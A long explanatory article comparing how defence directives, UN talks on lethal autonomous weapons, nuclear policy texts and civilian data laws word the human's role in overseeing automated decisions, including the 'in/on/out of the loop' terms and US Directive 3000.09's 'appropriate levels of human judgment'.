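# How the wording of human oversight changed in defence directives, UN weapons talks and civilian AI rules

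## What oversight wording does in a policy text

Laws, military directives and diplomatic texts about automated systems usually include a clause on the role a human must play. The wording of these clauses has changed several times since the 1970s. It changed again in 2026 at the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. A draft report of July 2026 required "human judgement and control" over such weapons, and the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called that requirement essential. The report that states adopted by consensus on 4 September instead uses "control and human judgment". The chair presented the report in those terms the following week, according to the transcript of the United Nations'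 *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The two phrases use the same four words in a different order. In the transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Pakistan's delegate objected that "control" without "human" in front of it could suggest a machine controlling itself. Israel's delegate welcomed the new order because people could read the old one as a call for ongoing human control over a weapon in operation.

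The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts has discussed these weapons since 2017, and from 2024 to 2026 it worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised throughout the talks. Consensus lets any one state hold up a phrase, which is probably part of why negotiators put so much effort into four words.

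### The steps of an attack and degrees of autonomy

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, characterizes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Identifying means classifying an object, such as recognizing an emitter as a military radar. Selecting means choosing that radar, rather than another, as the target. Engaging means applying force, by firing or by diving into the target. Many definitions, including the one in the US weapons directive, list only selecting and engaging. Adding "identify" to a list joined by "and" makes the definition narrower if read literally, because a weapon must then perform all three steps alone to meet it.

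Automation means handing a task to a machine. Autonomy concerns how much of the task the machine does alone, for how long, and in how varied a setting. Both are matters of degree. A missile that corrects its course towards a ship the crew has picked automates the steering and little else. An air defence system may perform every step, and Singapore's delegate pointed out that incoming threats can arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. Lending software may compute a score for a bank employee to consider, or it may also send the refusal. A reader therefore learns rather little from the label "autonomous" about what remains for a person to do, so the oversight clause has to specify it.

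### The force of texts and verbs

The same sentence can be legally binding in one document and only an aspiration in another. A treaty binds the states that join it, while a statute binds the people, companies and agencies within a legislature's jurisdiction, and courts can enforce it. France's data protection act of 1978 and the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 are statutes. EU regulations such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 and the AI Act of 2024 work much like statutes because they apply directly in every member state.

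"Directive" has two unrelated meanings in this subject. An EU directive, such as the Data Protection Directive of 1995, obliges member states to pass laws. A US defence directive, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, is an order from the Defense Department to its own personnel, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. A declaration, such as the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is a political promise. Governments that break it may damage their reputation, but breaking it is not illegal. A guidance note explains how a regulator interprets a statute. It creates no new duty, though an organisation that ignores it takes a risk.

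The UN expert group's output fits none of these classes neatly. In 2019 the group agreed on a set of non-binding guiding principles. Its later mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and France's delegate pointed out in September 2026 that the text is not a treaty. In November 2026 the review conference of the group's parent treaty agreed to more talks and, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

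How binding a policy text is depends mostly on its verbs. "Shall" is the traditional verb for imposing a duty in treaties and statutes. "Must" also imposes a duty, and many drafters now prefer it as plainer English. "Should" expresses a recommendation. The meaning of "will" depends on who is writing to whom. In a US defence directive it expresses an order to subordinates, while in a declaration it expresses what governments intend to do. When the Defense Department revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023, it replaced "shall" with "will" in the key sentence on human judgment, but the sentence was still an order.

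The December 2025 rolling text combines nearly all of these. States "shall refrain" from manufacturing or acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Commanders "may only" use the weapons in accordance with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The firmest statement about the human role is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance, which places no duty on anyone. States appear only in the next paragraph, where they "should ensure" such judgement and control through a list of measures.

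At the September 2026 session, the chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing. In the United Nations transcript of that day, the chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implies treaty language, while "should" would risk weakening obligations that states already have. Where the law already contains a "shall", adding a "should" can do more harm than leaving the point out, because a later reader may mistake the recommendation for the full obligation.

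"Must" remained in several paragraphs of the report, but Türkiye stated how it interpreted the word. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the meeting that "must" reflects only existing obligations and applies to each state to the extent of that state's own obligations. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks, and on its reading the word "must" in the report does not add to the obligations it already has.

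Delegates disagreed about the word "can". Bangladesh's delegate complained that expressions such as "can limit" risked making safeguards optional. The ICRC's delegate defended "can" in two of the measures, reading it to mean that the user must be able to take the action, whether or not the need arises. The word can carry either meaning. "Measures can include a time limit" lets the state choose whether to set one, whereas "ensure that the operator can stop the weapon" requires a working means of stopping it.

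### Six questions for an oversight clause

Six questions bring out what a clause demands.

1. Who is bound?
2. Which human must act?
3. What must that person do?
4. Over which decision?
5. At what moment?
6. By what standard, and with what force?

A hypothetical case shows how far the answers can differ. A loitering munition flies over an area until its sensors find a target, then dives into the target. Suppose a commander sends one to spend 30 minutes searching a valley for mobile radars. An operator can call off the attack over a radio link, but jamming or a ridge may cut the link.

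The UN characterization appears to cover this weapon. The chair recorded the group's understanding that a system counts if people give it a category of targets and it determines for itself which objects in that category to strike. The ICRC lists military radars among objects that are military "by nature", which are less likely to turn out to be civilian at the time of the strike. Its contrasting example is a bus that carried soldiers for a while and then went back to civilian use. However, the radar's military nature does not reduce the risk to people who have gathered beside it since the launch.

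A UN text on such a weapon would mainly bind the state that uses it. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, found that the expert group's 2026 framework puts few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities. The human who must act could be, for example, the engineer who defined what counts as a radar, the planner who drew the boundary of the search area, or the operator at the link. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that debate focuses too much on the operator and overlooks the control that people exercise earlier, in design and operational planning. This is a fair description of how such weapons work, but a clause that accepts any of these people is easier to satisfy, because engineers are involved in making every weapon.

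A policy text can specify what the person must do without specifying which decision it applies to. The campaign group Article 36, which introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, wanted an operator to take a positive action to initiate an attack. With the munition, that action could be launching it into the valley, after which the software chooses the target without further action by the operator. It could also be approving the dive onto one particular radar, in which case the weapon has to wait for the operator's answer over a link that may be down.

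The timing of the human determination matters most when circumstances change. Norway's delegate accepted that a determination before activation is sometimes enough, but argued that it is not always, because the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I requires reassessment. If the link fails in the twelfth minute and a bus stops beside a radar in the fifteenth, only limits set before launch can still protect the passengers. The December 2025 rolling text listed several such limits, on types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. It also had states ensure that the weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" contain a mechanism such as self-destruction. Because of the "or", a munition that has lost its link would seem to comply as long as it destroys itself at the end of the 30 minutes.

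Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander who checked the intelligence and planned the flight diligently has met the standard of care, whatever the weapon was capable of afterwards. The same commander could still breach a duty to retain the capacity to act on their judgement while the weapon is flying, because the link went down.

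The civilian case is a bank that uses software to score online loan applicants on income and repayment history, and refuses everyone below a cut-off. An employee may see each score and click to confirm the refusal. Here a statute can bind the bank directly, even if another company computed the score. The human who must act could be the employee, who at least on paper decides about one applicant at a time, or the manager who set the cut-off and so decides about all of them at once. The required act could be reading the file afresh or just clicking to confirm. Because the bank can reconsider a refusal later, which is impossible with a munition's strike, a rule may also place the human after the decision, as someone to whom the applicant can complain.

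### When a new wording weakens a duty

A new wording weakens an old one if it gives a looser answer to at least one of the six questions and no tighter answer elsewhere. An answer is looser if more kinds of conduct would satisfy it, and a missing answer counts as the loosest possible. The check for tighter answers covers the other five questions and the other clauses of the same text, since drafters often move a requirement without dropping it.

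Suppose a rule that an operator must approve each strike by a munition is replaced with a rule that a commander must approve its launch. If nothing else changes, the new rule is weaker, because one approval now covers whatever the weapon finds in half an hour. If the old rule said "should" and the new one says "must", the change is mixed, because the new rule requires less oversight but binds more people. The definition doesn't provide a way to weigh these two changes against each other, so it can't settle whether the new rule is weaker or stronger overall.

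This makes the test cautious, and it probably misses some real losses. A drafter could abolish the approval of individual strikes and add an extra hour of training for commanders, and the test would not count the change as a loss. It is better to call such a change a trade and describe both sides than to treat the six answers as if they added up to a score.

Deletions need the same care. By the September 2026 session, the chair's proposed list of limits no longer included the number of engagements. Norway's delegate accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" still covered it, but asked for the explicit reference to be restored, arguing that a cap on the number of strikes before some kind of reauthorization is concrete guidance. The deletion changes nothing if the broader phrase obliges commanders to set a cap, but it loosens the answer to the third question if the phrase only permits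 one.

### The main texts by date

| Date | Text | Key phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | French data protection act | "seul fondement" (sole basis) |
| 1995 | EU Data Protection Directive | "based solely on automated processing" |
| 2012 | US Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| 2013 | Article 36 paper | "meaningful human control" |
| 2016 | GDPR | "based solely on automated processing" |
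| 2019 | UN expert group's guiding principles | "human responsibility" |
| January 2023 | US Directive 3000.09, revised | "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | "responsible human chain of command and control" |
| 2024 | EU AI Act | "human oversight" |
| June 2025 | UK Data (Use and Access) Act | "meaningful human involvement" |
| December 2025 | GGE on LAWS, rolling text | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
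| July 2026 | UN expert group's draft report | "human judgement and control" |
| September 2026 | UN expert group's final report | "control and human judgment" |

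## In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than every text in that table. It comes from control engineering, where a loop is a cycle of measurement and correction. A gunner tracking an aircraft sees how far off the sight is, turns a handle to correct it, and looks again. The gunner is part of the loop, along with the sight and the motors. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) traced the term to American work on missile fire control in the 1950s. The first clear printed use they found is in a 1958 naval research report.

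Engineers of the time did not see the person in the loop mainly as a safeguard. Birmingham and Taylor argued in 1954 that a control system works best when the operator's task is "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". People can adapt to a badly designed machine, which is useful, but this also makes them hard to describe in equations. Birmingham wanted mechanical parts to replace people wherever feasible. "Out of the loop" was a catchphrase by 1963, according to Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo programme. The earliest use of "on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found dates from 2000 and concerns devices that let people feel virtual museum objects, not the supervision of a machine.

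### Ten levels of automation

Human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, produced a finer scale. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined remotely controlled vehicles for underwater search and recovery. They thought nobody could yet build a fully autonomous one, so they set out ten levels between manual and automatic operation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few options, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether the person is told afterwards.

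Most later authors cite a condensed list that Sheridan published with two colleagues in 2000. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the 1978 original and argued that researchers had forgotten much of its detail. Its title limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", so a level described one decision, not a whole machine. At level 6 of the original, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the condensed list gives the person "a restricted time to veto", so a veto window of half a second would fit only the later wording.

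The looser wording reached the UN weapons talks, though neither list was a rule. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted the scale to five levels for delegates. At the fourth level, a human "has restricted time to veto" the program's target. Sharkey rated that level unacceptable, partly because a short veto period leaves no time for doubt. Sheridan had already remarked that people took the published levels more seriously than expected. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objected to using a single scale because it implies that more automation must mean less human control, whereas a designer can aim for a high degree of both.

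### From engineering to military policy

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, refers to a different loop, the OODA loop, a fighter pilot's model of combat in which one observes, orients, decides and acts. The plan predicts that by 2047 technology could cut this cycle to microseconds or nanoseconds. It says humans "will no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'", meaning "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". In the next sentence, it goes further and predicts systems that could make combat decisions "without necessarily requiring human input".

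This was a conditional forecast. Political and military leaders would first have to resolve the legal and ethical questions, and the humans monitoring a mission would keep the ability to override the system "instantaneously". Since nobody can react within a microsecond, such an override could apply only to the mission as a whole, not to each decision within it.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, did much to spread the three-part scheme. The report called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and presented the scheme as already in common use. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". On-the-loop weapons do so under the oversight of an operator "who can override the robots' actions". Out-of-the-loop weapons do so "without any human input or interaction". But the report also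 counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, those with so little supervision that they were effectively out of the loop. It evidently did not rely on the label alone to show how much control a person had.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, quotes American officials who used these terms to describe a shift away from keeping a human in the loop. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North American air defence, told senators that the military had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" to operate at "the speed of relevance". Four years later Craig Martell, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, said that the department could probably no longer keep a human in the loop for every decision a machine makes by itself.

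A regular speaker on defence panels, writing in the magazine Providence, recalls many occasions on which officials assured audiences that department policy always requires a human in the loop. The speaker replies that this has never been the policy outside nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) also wrongly attributes that requirement to the department's weapons directive, whose standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment".

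### What the person can do, and when

| Term | What the person can do | When | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approve or refuse the action | Before the system acts | The system does not act |
| On the loop | Stop the action | While the system still allows it | The system acts |
| Out of the loop | Neither approve nor stop the individual action | Only before activation or after the event | The system acts |

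The last column shows the main practical difference. If the person doesn't respond, an in-the-loop weapon holds its strike, while an on-the-loop weapon goes ahead. Sharkey argues that letting a strike go ahead by default undermines the presumptions in international humanitarian law that protect civilians. A broken radio link has the same effect as no response, so an on-the-loop weapon that keeps going after losing contact becomes out-of-the-loop.

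Usage varies, though. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a British training card made with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, describes in-the-loop systems as requiring human input "at every stage". A weapon that needs a human only for the final command would meet Human Rights Watch's definition but not this one. The card also lists people "over", "beside" and "after" the loop. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group gave the loop terms other meanings for civilian AI.

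### Three loops around one munition

The loitering munition that searches a valley for mobile radars fits all three terms, depending on which decision the speaker has in mind.

If the decision is the launch, the commander is in the loop, because the weapon stays on the ground until someone approves.

If the decision in question is which radar to attack, the operator is on the loop while the radio link works, because they can call off the munition's dive. When a ridge blocks the signal, the operator is out of the loop, even though the weapon and its software are unchanged. The operator would be in the loop for this decision only if the munition had to wait for approval before each dive.

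Third, the loop could be the campaign. Commanders who review the day's results and decide whether to send more munitions tomorrow are then in the loop, even if nobody saw any of the targets before the munitions hit them. So an official could say that this weapon has a human in the loop, a critic could say that the human is out of it, and both would be telling the truth.

The article in Providence finds the same ambiguity in a much older weapon, the AMRAAM air-to-air missile, which entered service in 1991. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which then flies to a set area, switches on its own radar and calculates how to intercept the target. The pilot is in the loop for the attack but not for the steering. The munition is a harder case because its commander chose only a category of object and a search area, rather than a specific target as the AMRAAM pilot did.

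Even experienced people disagree about what counts as being in the loop. DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, considers a human who only gives the initial order to be out of the loop. The jurist James Baker holds that a human is always in the loop in some way, since people write the code and choose to deploy the machine. On Baker's reading, a rule requiring a human in the loop would not exclude any weapon.

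Sheridan and Verplank's original title suggests fixing this by naming the single step. "A person must approve each dive" would leave little doubt about the person's role in using the munition. Leaving the step out matters because, as Johnson and colleagues explain, almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough.

### The case for dropping the terms

DiNapoli wants the Defense Department to stop using the scheme, partly because of the ambiguity just described. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop if the loop includes steering, and on the loop if it covers only speed and distance.

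A more serious objection is that the terms specify a person's position but not their knowledge, time or authority. DiNapoli uses a list by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price of nine roles that people play in automated decisions. A person who corrects the system's errors and a "warm body", whose presence preserves a human job, are both equally in the loop.

A human in or on the loop may do very little, as with the American C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A former operator quoted by DiNapoli says the human "just presses the button" that authorizes the weapon to track and destroy the projectile. That sounds like approval, which would put the human in the loop. The military writer Peter Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, says the operator has only a veto and half a second to use it, which would put the same person on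 the loop. In both accounts, the operator has little time to think.

DiNapoli also objects that the loop terms draw attention to the operator and away from the designers. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The case is good evidence that people blame whoever was nearest the controls, but weaker evidence against the loop terms, because the ship was not choosing its own course and the investigators did find the design fault. DiNapoli's remaining objection, that the terms start with the machine and then fit the human in, is a matter of emphasis. The proposed replacement term for targeting is "meaningful human control", which is also hard to define.

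The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), by Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, goes after the belief that a supervisor can intervene meaningfully at all. They make seven points:

1. Nobody can oversee all the sensors, data and software that make up the loop.
2. Few people can interrogate code while it is running.
3. Supervisors of autonomous systems get bored.
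4. Many systems act too fast for anyone to challenge them.
5. Remote supervision adds delays and leaves out information.
6. The "human" usually belongs to a narrow group that may not represent the people affected.
7. Automation erodes the skills that supervisors need.

The points about boredom, speed and skill are empirical claims about supervisors' performance. The first two require too much of the operator, at least for weapons. An operator who sees a bus beside the radar can abort the munition's dive without reading its running code, given a working link and a few seconds.

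Leins and Kaspersen also say that policymakers took an engineering term for a human who could halt the system and turned it into "on the loop" to distance people further. The Air Force plan openly describes a move towards monitoring, which supports the claim about distance. The claim about the original term overstates the engineers' concern with safety. Monitoring for safety was a secondary idea in the 1950s, and Birmingham and Taylor used "human in the loop" for the component that resembled an amplifier.

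### What "in the loop" still has in its favour

Inspectors can check compliance with "in the loop" more easily than with the vaguer phrases that officials now prefer. Once a text names the decision, the phrase means that a human must approve it before the system acts. Engineers can test whether a weapon will fire without an approval signal, and a log can record who approved each strike and when. They can't test for "appropriate" judgment in this way. The loop terms also make it easier to see when a proposal would reduce the human's role. When O'Shaughnessy proposed moving from "in" to "on", senators could tell that the human would be doing less.

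The check has to cover every mode of the weapon. Human Rights Watch described a South Korean sentry robot as unable to fire without a human command, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode.

An approval can pass the check and still be inadequate. Sharkey rates a system that selects a target and waits for a human's approval as unacceptable, because operators tend to accept what the computer proposes. Sharkey would require a person to deliberate about the target before the attack, with full awareness of the area and a way to abort. Sharkey also rates vetoes and full autonomy as unacceptable, so the ranking is a reason to add conditions to the approval rather than remove it.

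### The nuclear exception

The Defense Department did promise a human in the loop in one document, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The Providence article quotes its commitment to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This is much more exact than the usual slogan, because it names the decision and includes the people who handle warnings before the president decides. Its loosest word is "critical", since whoever decides which actions are critical also decides how far the promise reaches. In October 2024, DiNapoli reports, the White House went from promise to prohibition, and its framework for AI in national security barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from those actions.

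Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima the following month and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That political statement brought in a second nuclear power, but it covered only the decision, not the warnings that inform it.

Congress then took up the subject in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) presented this as the policy that Biden and Xi had agreed on, but the wording is different again. According to the text quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions. The Center summarized the section as a directive to keep nuclear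 weapons under "meaningful human control", a phrase that is not in the sentence it quotes.

"Positive human actions" is firm language, and an inspector can look for such actions, as for approval. The rest of the section is softer than the 2022 promise. "Should" replaces "will", and ETO AGORA's entry on the *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* gives the section's title as "Sense of Congress", a form that normally expresses an opinion and creates no enforceable duty. The requirement of human action now covers executing a decision but not informing it. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, explained in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning while leaving the final authorization to humans. The section did not cancel the 2022 promise, but that promise was made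 in a posture review, which, like a defence directive, can change without a vote in Congress.

By 2026 the debate had moved from wording to practice. In September the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that AI was being integrated into nuclear systems without the necessary guardrails, and called for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) noted that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could change how they process, verify and present information.

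Governments probably kept firm wording for nuclear weapons because it required them to give up little. A president who alone can order a nuclear strike does not want to share that power with software, and the order is a single, rare decision that is easy to specify in a text. A mistaken launch would also be catastrophic for both sides, so each government gains by reassuring the other. Shooting down rockets is different, because waiting for a person may mean missing the rocket.

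These reasons apply most clearly to the order itself. They are weaker for early warning, where faster processing could give leaders more time to decide. Yet the best-known human intervention took place in early warning. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air defence officer, received computer warnings of an American missile attack and judged that the system had malfunctioned. His job was to inform the leadership, not to execute its decision. The 2022 promise covers an American officer in that position, while section 1638 requires human action only after the president has decided.

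## Appropriate levels of human judgment in the US weapons directive

The American promise to keep a human in the loop covers only nuclear weapons. For other weapons with autonomous functions, the main rule is one sentence in Directive 3000.09. The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers to build such weapons so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its replacement, also titled *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps that phrase.

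### A duty of design

The directive requires weapons to "allow" commanders and operators to exercise judgment, so a weapon complies if it gives them the opportunity, whether or not they use it.

Other clauses cover how people use that opportunity. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapons must act "with appropriate care" and within the law of war. The military departments must certify that operators have been trained in exercising judgment. The 2023 version also incorporated the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, one of which is that personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". That principle is the closest the directive comes to ordering anyone to exercise judgment, and it applies only to AI capabilities.

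The key sentence binds the department's own organisations but leaves open most of the six questions about oversight clauses. It mentions both commanders and operators, so the judgment of either might be enough. "The use of force" could mean a single dive by a munition, its launch, or a whole operation. The sentence does not specify when the judgment must happen, and neither version's glossary defines "appropriate" or "human judgment".

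The directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never meant that a person must approve each strike. The directive has a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, which by definition select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it exempts some of them from that procedure. If appropriate judgment meant approving every strike, no autonomous weapon could comply, and there would be no reason to have a procedure for approving them.

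The directive also does not require a supervisor who can stop the weapon in every case, because its definition treats supervised weapons as only one type of autonomous weapon. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute article on the American position published at West Point, interprets the standard more strictly, holding that commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override the system when necessary. The directive does require clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions, and the AI principles call for the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended, but neither guarantees that someone can stop each engagement.

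### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The most visible change, from "shall be designed" to "will be designed", was a stylistic one that follows from the Pentagon's drafting rules. The Department of Defense's *General changes to all standards* (2012), a list of such rules from June 2012, replaced "shall" with "must" and "will" for required actions. The directive signed that November still used "shall" in its key sentence, as did the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the same directive with changes made in May 2017. The current guide, the Department of War's *DoW Issuance Style Guide* (2025), which uses the department's new name, also replaces "shall" with "must" or "will". It reserves "will" for an action that "is required or will be required in the future".

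The removal of the word "human" is similar. "Human operator" became "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, and "human-supervised" became "operator-supervised", but both versions define an operator as a person. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a line-by-line commentary, Scharre (2023) jokes that nobody need worry about "bots controlling bots". He led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, so he is not a neutral reader, but the glossary supports his point.

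Other edits did change what the department requires.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key verb | "shall be designed" | "will be designed" | None |
| Person at the controls | "human operator" | "operator" | None |
| Supervised weapons | "human-supervised" | "operator-supervised" | None |
| Result of testing and training | "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | "provide sufficient confidence" that they do | Looser |
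| Limits on engagements | Timeframe | Timeframe, geographic area and other constraints | Tighter |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A type of target does not count as a group | Tighter |
| Modified weapons | Little guidance on new approval | New approval if the changes are substantial | Tighter |
| Lost communications | Explicit rule for some semi-autonomous weapons | No such rule | Looser, with a partial substitute |
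| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | No senior review | Looser |
| Request for a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials | Looser |

Scharre calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". It is also more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to fool it. A new glossary passage similarly softens the goal of minimizing failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" rather than to the lowest possible level.

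However, the 2023 version requires designers to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. It also assigns the duty to design for human judgment to specific officials, including the secretaries of the military departments. The key sentence in the 2012 version did not name anyone responsible for this duty, and the list of responsibilities gave those officials only related tasks, such as reducing failures and training operators.

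The 2012 version required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not start choosing its own targets if the radio link failed. The 2023 version drops this rule, and the effect of this change is harder to assess. A drone built to pick its own targets after losing contact would still need senior review, because the 2023 version exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. The 2012 version would also have required review, as it did for any weapon outside its listed policies. The main loss is an explicit instruction to engineers, which also covered unintended behaviour.

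A smaller edit changed the definition of target selection. In 2012 the Department of Defense defined it as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and in 2023 as the "identification" of a target for engagement. A determination sounds more like a decision, whereas identification can mean just recognizing an object. The UN rolling text treats identifying and selecting as separate steps, so a lawyer using both documents could easily misread one.

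### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

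At the first review, the officials verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment in the "envisioned planning and employment processes". They also check that the weapon keeps its engagements within limits of time and area, that its design and intended use account for risks to non-targets, and that a preliminary legal review is complete. At the second review, they check for a demonstration that the weapon's interfaces, doctrine and training allow appropriate judgment.

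The 2023 version exempts weapons used in any of these ways:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

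The last three exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. A weapon that falls under any of the four exemptions doesn't need senior review, but it must still meet the directive's requirement on human judgment and go through ordinary testing and legal review.

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is new, and Scharre points out that it lacks the condition about sudden or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that the exemption depends heavily on the word "defending", since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. A robotic dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval, and could fight a tank formation it happened to meet. The limit to materiel targets protects people less than it seems to, because tanks usually have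 people inside.

The 2023 version also extends the exemption for defending crewed bases to weapons elsewhere on the network. Under the old version, people had to be at the same site, where they could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Breaking Defense concluded that a remote weapon may now keep firing if the network fails and no supervisor is on site. The glossary makes this doubtful, because it requires an operator-supervised weapon to be designed so that operators can stop engagements "in the event of a weapon system failure", and it includes jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A weapon that nobody can stop once the link goes down arguably does not qualify for the exemption. But the directive does not address this case directly, and the old requirement to have people on site was a simpler safeguard.

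The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 directive listed the policy, acquisition "and" Joint Chiefs officials as those who could request a waiver. The new version says "or", so in theory, as Scharre notes, one official can ask without the others' agreement. The old clause did not let the deputy secretary waive the legal review, and the new clause drops that exception. Legal reviews are still required, however, because a separate paragraph orders the military departments to carry them out, and the waiver does not cover that paragraph. The waiver does not cover the key sentence on human judgment either, so a weapon with a waiver still has to meet that standard, but the senior officials don't check whether it does.

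It is unclear how often officials have used the procedure. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Either no proposal had met the criteria, or those that did had received waivers. In January 2023 the Pentagon would no longer comment on specific weapons, according to Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

In Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system. The directive also does not cover laboratory work or field experiments. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure was meant to give project managers a "green light". Wareham called the directive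 "not a policy of self-restraint".

### The case for "judgment" over "control"

American diplomats have for years defended the directive's phrase against "meaningful human control". Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, quotes their warning that the rival phrase "obscures rather than clarifies the genuine challenges". In a 2018 paper on human-machine interaction for the UN expert group, the United States argued that the key issue is whether "machines help effectuate the intention of commanders and the operators of weapon systems".

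The argument rests on the fact that a person can have control without exercising judgment. The 2018 paper describes a hypothetical operator who can control every aspect of a weapon but uses hardly any judgment, reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever strikes the weapon recommends. C-RAM operators seem to be in a similar position. A commander can also exercise a lot of judgment but have little control after launch, for example by studying a site for days, establishing that it contains only radars, and then launching a missile that finds its own way there.

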